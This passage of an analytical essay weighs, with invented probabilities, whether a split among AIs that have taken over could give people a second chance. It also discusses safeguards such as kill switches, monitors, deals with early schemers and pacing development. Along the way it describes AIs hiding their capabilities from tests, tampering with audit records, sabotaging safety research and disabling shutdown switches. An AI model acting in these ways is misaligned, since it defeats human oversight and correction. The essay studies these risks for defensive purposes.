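History cannot supply probabilities for a split among AIs, but a calculation with invented ones shows which conditions matter most. Suppose that after a takeover there is a 60% chance that enough people survive to act. If they do, there is a 20% chance that the victors split in time to help them. There is then a 10% chance that people have something decisive to offer before the factions settle, and finally a 30% chance that a faction makes a deal with people and keeps it. The chance that people bargain their way to a second chance is

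0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0036,

or 0.36%, which is about one takeover in 280.

A split could also kill people. If half of all splits turn into wars that kill 30% of the survivors, the expected loss from a split is 15% of the survivors. Before anyone knows whether the victors will split, the expected loss is 3%, because victors split in only a fifth of cases.

It would make no sense to subtract 3% from 0.36%, because the two figures measure different things from different starting points. The 0.36% is the probability of an event, counted from the moment of the takeover, while the 3% is the average share of people killed, counted from a later moment, after the takeover has already killed people. A fair comparison starts both counts at the split. From then on, the probability that people get a second chance is 3% (0.1 × 0.3), and the expected share of people killed is 15%.

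Whether a split would be good news also depends on how much a second chance is worth. With these numbers, it would be good news only if each person who gets a second chance gains more than five times what each person who dies loses. Few people would value limited autonomy in one valley that highly. Some would value regained control that highly, especially if they count future generations, but then they would also have to count the chance that a war kills everyone.

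| Change to the example | Chance of a second chance after a takeover | Expected loss of survivors, given a split | How many times the loss from a death a second chance must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36% | 15% | 5 |
| The victors are certain to split | 1.8% | 15% | 5 |
| People have something decisive in 50% of splits | 1.8% | 15% | 1 |
| People have something decisive in 1% of splits | 0.036% | 15% | 50 |
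| A faction makes and keeps a deal 80% of the time | 0.96% | 15% | 1.9 |
| 80% of splits become wars that kill 60% | 0.36% | 48% | 16 |
| 10% of splits become wars that kill 10% | 0.36% | 1% | 0.3 |

A more likely split makes a second chance more likely, but expected deaths rise in proportion, so the split is no better for people. Whether a split helps people depends much more on what they have to offer than on how likely it is.

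The inputs may also depend on each other. If people had something decisive only when the factions were at war, many of those who stood to gain would die first. If the probability of having it were 20% in a war and zero otherwise, a second chance would have to be worth about seven times the loss from a death.

A split could also help people who never made a deal, by preventing something worse. If united AIs would have gone on to kill 40% of the survivors and a split halved that, the split would save 20% of them but kill 15%. People therefore have the most reason to welcome a split if they think united AIs would be very deadly, or that AIs would still need people when they split.

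### Whether to accept more takeover risk

Suppose that people lose everything in a takeover unless they get a second chance, which restores everything. A developer who would otherwise accept at most a 10% risk of takeover for some benefit could then accept up to 10.04%. With much more hopeful inputs (90% for survival, 50% for a split, 50% for something decisive and 80% for a deal), the probability of a second chance is 18% and the limit rises to 12.2%. Neither limit accounts for the people a new war would kill.

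*The Creative Parasite*, an online essay, argues that a split is all but inevitable. In its account, communication delays will put the parts of a superintelligence out of step until it breaks into competing factions, with gaps between them where people can act. But delays on Earth are tiny, and copies can correct each other's errors. Even if a split were certain, the developer's limit would rise only from 10% to about 10.2%.

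The possibility of a split deserves more attention when people must choose between dangers of similar size. If two plans carried the same risk of takeover, but one would probably leave a single AI in charge and the other an alliance, the alliance might give survivors more chances to regain control. But an alliance might also lead to a deadlier war, so the choice is not obvious even then.

An order enforced by AIs might also never break up, especially if new copies kept correcting older ones. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill adds that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever first receives them could keep them forever. One reader asked whether lasting institutions with conflicting values would fight until selection changed them. They might, but factions that could not conquer each other's territory might instead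 stay divided and never need human allies.

Motivated reasoning could also distort the estimate. Raising each of the four inputs in the first example by half makes the result about five times larger, and nobody could prove the new inputs wrong. Developers who wanted to go ahead would be tempted to choose them, although most of the people who would die in a takeover would have no say in the decision. The chance of a later split is too small and too uncertain to justify any noticeable increase in takeover risk.

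It could still justify some preparation, particularly where the same measures make a takeover less likely.

### Keeping AI dependent on people

Mohseni ends his analysis of bargaining between people and AI with six recommendations for the period when people still have leverage. One is to monitor AI's capabilities and also its dependence on people, meaning how much of the labour, chips and power it needs still requires human work.

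Average automation across industries could be a misleading measure of whether AIs still need people. Suppose machines can do 95% of the necessary mining, 90% of chip production and 40% of power-grid maintenance without people. The average is 75%, but if AIs need all three and cannot substitute one for another, they can produce at most 40% of their full output alone. One breakthrough in grid maintenance could raise that to 90%, so the least automated tasks deserve the closest attention.

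Before a takeover, people can stop an AI that relies on their work. That dependence would also help after a takeover if the victors split before replacing the workers. But it may not last. As Mohseni notes, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. A company that kept human technicians for safety would also have higher costs than a competitor that automated. Governments would probably have to require human roles in chip factories and power grids, and persuade other governments to do the same.

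Another recommendation is to preserve people's ability to damage or disrupt AI systems, for example with switches that let staff disconnect a data centre by hand. This ability would be people's only leverage once AI no longer needed them. Like any threat of sabotage, the switches would matter less as the AI economy grew, and a misaligned AI would have reason to disable them first.

Whoever controls a chokepoint in computing has leverage that everyone else may lack. Mohseni therefore treats control of computing as a question of who benefits, and cites research finding that states tend to be less accountable when they depend little on their citizens' taxes. A few officials or executives who could shut down the world's AIs might use that power mainly for themselves, so public oversight of it would matter even if AIs never tried to take over.

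### Commitments while people can still stop AI

Suppose people now receive 30 units of resources and the AI receives 10, and both would keep these amounts if development stopped. If development continues, the total grows to 200, but the AI becomes strong enough to give people only 20. People who foresee this will stop development. Both sides would do better if development continued and the AI gave people 40, but people have no reason to believe it would.

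Mohseni proves a general version of this result and recommends that, while people can still halt AI development, they build devices that bind AI to future terms. A device built later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power and would have to restrain a party that might be able to outwit its enforcers.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this point about deals before an intelligence explosion. For example, two parties might each have an even chance of getting all 100 units of some resource. If each extra unit is worth less to them than the last, both would rather agree now to take 50 each. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share. However, an AI with insatiable goals might value the gamble as much as the equal split, and would then need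 some other reason to agree.

Technical preparation could make agreements easier to enforce. The AI Futures Project scenario relies on devices that let inspectors confirm what a server is doing, and its author notes that they work only because people invested in them beforehand. Such devices could help governments verify a slowdown long before any takeover. They would do little after a takeover if the AIs had removed them, so they are mainly useful for preventing one.

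If people stop developing any AI that proves highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it is aligned. In Mohseni's model, an AI gains by hiding its abilities if it loses less than (1 − η)*V* by doing so, where *V* is the value of being allowed to continue and η is the chance that tests detect the concealment. If *V* is 10 and η is 0.6, an AI will hide its abilities whenever it loses less than 4 by doing so. When this condition holds and highly capable AIs are fairly rare, all of them hide their abilities, and testers learn nothing about capability from the results. Mohseni therefore recommends that decisions to halt development depend on more than capability.

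He also recommends choosing monitors from outside the AI population they watch, and making the expected penalty for misalignment at least as large as what an aligned AI gives up for people. Both would make it harder for misaligned AIs to spread before a takeover, while people can still impose the penalty.

### Deals with early misaligned AIs

People might be able to exploit divisions among misaligned AIs before any of them took over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to have a good chance of seizing power. Such an AI could lose out if later, stronger AIs with different goals took over, so people could reward it for helping to prevent that. This resembles hoping for an ally among divided victors, but people would still run the data centres and could offer much more than after a takeover.

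The less an AI trusted people to keep a deal, the larger the share of the future it would want in return for not trying to take over. An AI that had a 2% chance of taking over, and otherwise expected nothing, would want more than a 2% share if it were sure people would keep the deal. If it thought there was only a 50% chance that they would, it would want more than 4%.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* divides what people might seek in a trade into evidence of misalignment, useful work, and a promise not to attempt a takeover. People can check some evidence immediately, such as when a retired AI points out where its copies secretly sabotaged safety research. A promise not to seize power is much harder to check. The essay therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon over improving people's ability to make long-term promises.

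It also explains why deals might fail. A safety group or a company has no authority to give away a share of humanity's future. If AI improves very quickly, deals might be useful only briefly, because AIs could go from being easy to control to being too powerful to pay off. An AI that received money to spend freely might also use it to prepare a takeover.

A more basic doubt is whether an AI can want anything. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that such deals are hard to discuss without treating AI like a person. The *taxonomy* requires only that an AI behave better when people offer it a deal and respond to signs of whether they will honour it. Experiments could test both behaviours without settling whether the AI is conscious.

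#### A record of honesty

AIs have good reason to distrust people's offers. Developers control most of what an AI sees and routinely test it in fictional situations. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that this makes it hard for AIs to judge whether a promise is real.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes a partial solution. A company would reserve a pair of markers for statements that it promises are true, and filter those markers out of everyone else's messages. Only designated staff could use the markers, and a compliance officer would review each use and report every quarter. Future models' training data would include internal records of how the company followed the policy, including violations. The company would also keep the weights of deployed models so that it could later compensate those models for any harm they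 suffered by helping.

The policy would restrict some useful research. Testers learn how a model behaves by inventing situations, including false offers of cooperation, but each false offer makes a real one less believable. As a compromise, Forethought suggests that testers could still deceive models about many things, but not make false offers to models that don't know about the policy. It makes an exception for models that must withstand any possible input.

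A human record of keeping promises to AIs might survive a takeover, because the victors would have been trained on it or could look it up. It would make a faction more willing to reward people before they had done the work. But it would not make the faction more honest, and the larger danger is that the stronger side would break its promises. The main benefit of keeping promises to AIs would come before a takeover, when people still had something to give and AIs had to decide whether to believe them.

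#### Contracts and property for AIs

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. They argue that an AI with profitable trade ahead of it has more to lose from a conflict with people. Goldstein compares this to the view that trading partners are less likely to go to war.

Mohseni replies that such rights protect people only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and that the gains from trade disappear as AIs stop needing people. A law that still protected people after that would need an enforcer, either another AI, whose attitude to people would then matter, or a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people.

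Courts would also have to know which AI they were dealing with. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two copies of the AI model Claude, one asked to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book it to Copenhagen. Nobody can easily say whether the copies are partners or competitors. The paper proposes corporations run by AIs, which would hold resources and answer for what their members did. Such a corporation could give even a quite misaligned AI limited permissions and a small share of its resources in return for work. This could help ordinary commerce, and it would give people a record of which AIs kept their agreements. But it would also let AIs accumulate wealth and practise organising themselves, so people would need to limit the amounts and permissions while they could still enforce those limits.

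### Knowledge and supplies outside AI control

Survivors of a takeover would need food, water and medicine even if none of the AIs wanted to bargain with them. Communities could keep seed, hand tools, medical supplies and printed repair manuals in several places, and maintain wells and small power sources that work without a network. Some of these preparations would be worth making just for a pandemic, a long power cut or a cyberattack.

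Regular exercises in which staff ran a hospital or waterworks without AI would preserve more of experienced workers' practical knowledge than manuals would. They would also show which tasks people had already forgotten how to do.

Reserves would mostly improve the chance of survival. If they raised it from 60% to 70% in the opening example, the probability of a second chance through bargaining would rise only from 0.36% to 0.42%. Reserves would give people little to bargain with, unless they preserved skills that a damaged faction lacked. They would also be of limited use against a hostile AI, which could find most stores through purchase records or satellite images. Small, scattered reserves would be harder to destroy than a few large ones, and an AI with no wish to kill people might not bother to destroy them.

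### Whether to build many different AIs

Having several different AIs instead of one raises the chance that at least one is aligned, but also the chance that at least one is misaligned, just as having several factions makes both a protector and a destroyer more likely. If each AI independently has a 20% chance of being aligned, going from one AI to four raises the chance of at least one aligned AI from 20% to 59%, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI from 80% to 99.8%. If each has an 80% chance of being aligned, the first chance rises from 80% to 99.8% and the second from 20% to 59%. Variety therefore looks better to people who are pessimistic about alignment, provided that one aligned AI can hold off the rest.

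The AI Futures Project describes advantages on both sides when an aligned AI competes with misaligned ones. A misaligned AI can break laws and act without asking anyone, and has more use for weapons in fields where attack is easier than defence. An aligned AI has human support, and it benefits from telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. In the project's scenario, human support includes most of America's computing power, which lets the aligned AI overtake its rivals. Mohseni is less hopeful, and argues that one well-aligned AI is not enough if others with substantial resources are misaligned.

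Having more AIs also creates more possible conflicts. Four AIs form six pairs. If each pair independently had a 5% chance of a destructive conflict, the chance of at least one would be about 26%, compared with 5% for two AIs.

The differences between the AIs matter as well as their number. Goldstein suggests building AIs with a wide range of architectures, so that they find it hard to act together against people. But AIs that think in very different ways would also have fewer obvious points of agreement, so the differences that make it hard for them to conspire might also make it hard for them to agree to spare cities.

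According to the AI Futures Project, a close race between developers encourages them to spend less on safety, though it may also bring powerful AIs into public use sooner and so alert society to the danger. Even without a race, a developer could train several different models and use them to check each other, or governments could support independent monitors. Either approach would provide some of the benefit of variety before a takeover without adding another contender for power.

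### Making conflict between AIs less destructive

Goldstein uses a game to illustrate the problem of limiting a war. Each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, limited war is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to choose it too, so both sides could want a limited war and still fight a total one.

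Goldstein proposes clear distinctions between civilian and military AIs, and mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of published "price lists", which here might match each human city to a cluster of AI computers. Another step would be to build data centres away from cities. Goldstein warns that when data centres are inside cities, people may be unable to attack the AIs without killing large numbers of civilians. The same would be true of one AI attacking another. After a takeover, a price list would do little unless some faction was willing to enforce it on people's behalf, but the location of the data centres would still matter.

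Researchers are also working on how AIs reach agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies AI agents that negotiate their own contracts, which raises the problem of how an outside authority can know what they agreed to. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI negotiators could make commitments based on their values instead of showing each other their code, but it leaves open how to stop an agent from pretending to have principles.

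Better agreements between AI factions would make war less likely, but they would also make a split harder for people to exploit, since factions that could trust each other would have less need of human help. Suppose that such research halved both the chance of war and people's chance of a deal. In the opening example, a split would then give humanity a 1.5% probability of a second chance and an expected loss of 7.5%. Anyone who thought the original split was bad news should prefer this one. A more serious objection is that AIs could use the same methods to conspire before a takeover, so people should be able to read any contracts their AIs make.

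Training AIs to avoid threats is a narrower goal. Suppose an AI gains 10 units if the victim of its threat gives in, and loses 5 units by carrying out the threat if the victim refuses. Making the threat is worthwhile only if the victim gives in more than a third of the time. Developers could try to train AIs never to make threats and rarely to give in to them. Rarely giving in is risky, because if another AI miscalculates and carries out a threat against people, they suffer because the AI protecting them refused to give in.

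This training might be valuable even if alignment otherwise failed. An AI that had the wrong goals but refused to threaten hostages would be less dangerous in a war. But a victorious AI that could modify itself might drop this refusal if it found threats useful.

Some of this might depend on the data AIs are trained on. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI in training data can be self-fulfilling, making models more or less aligned. One of its test questions describes an AI that could alter its own rewards so that betraying other AIs seemed better than cooperating. If the paper is right, training on examples of AIs settling disputes peacefully might help, and training on many stories of treacherous AIs might do harm.

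### Planning to turn AIs against each other

People could try to make a split more likely by spreading suspicion among AIs or training them to be rivals. One of Goldstein's proposals is a mild version of this, giving each AI a strong national identity so that it feels attached to an existing state instead of a new AI government. This might discourage AIs from conspiring worldwide, but it could also draw them into wars between states.

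The case for deliberately planning to split the AIs is that any alliance against people needs trust, and people are better able to damage that trust before a takeover than after one. But doing so could also weaken people's own agreements with AIs. Suppose a plan raises the chance of a split from 20% to 30%, but AIs learn of it and become half as likely to make and keep a deal with people. The probability of a second chance then falls from 0.36% to 0.27%, while the expected loss among people who survive the takeover rises from 3% to 4.5%.

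Such a plan would also be hard to hide. AIs that read the internet or worked inside the organisation could discover it, and it might enter their successors' training data. If they concluded that people wanted them to destroy each other, they would have a new common interest. A false report of an imminent attack could start a real one, and people would have no way to call it off.

Open checks are much easier to defend because they don't require lying to the AIs. One AI can audit another's code, and a developer can reward an AI that reports sabotage. These checks can fail. In the AI Futures Project scenario, two AIs test each other's alignment, but the misaligned one has tampered with its records and casts enough doubt on its accuser to confuse the human experts. Still, an honest AI loses nothing from open checks, and people can keep using them after everyone knows about them.

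### Slowing down while people still can

Several 2026 proposals would use people's remaining leverage to control the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories want society to have the option of gaining more time, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

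In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, goes further by outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside companies, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also delayed training. The proposals were poorly received outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

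The theory of commitment problems supports slower development, since sudden jumps in power make promises hard to keep. Goldstein likewise recommends limiting the growth of AI capabilities and the ability of AIs to improve AIs. But if speed limits depended only on measured capability, AIs would have a reason to hide what they could do. Evaluators with good access to a company might notice AIs doing this, but they would need to look at more than test scores.

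None of these proposals depends on a split among victorious AIs. They would apply while people could still switch the systems off. Mohseni argues that people should use that time to develop ways to verify alignment, enforce commitments and give AIs goals that limited resources can satisfy.
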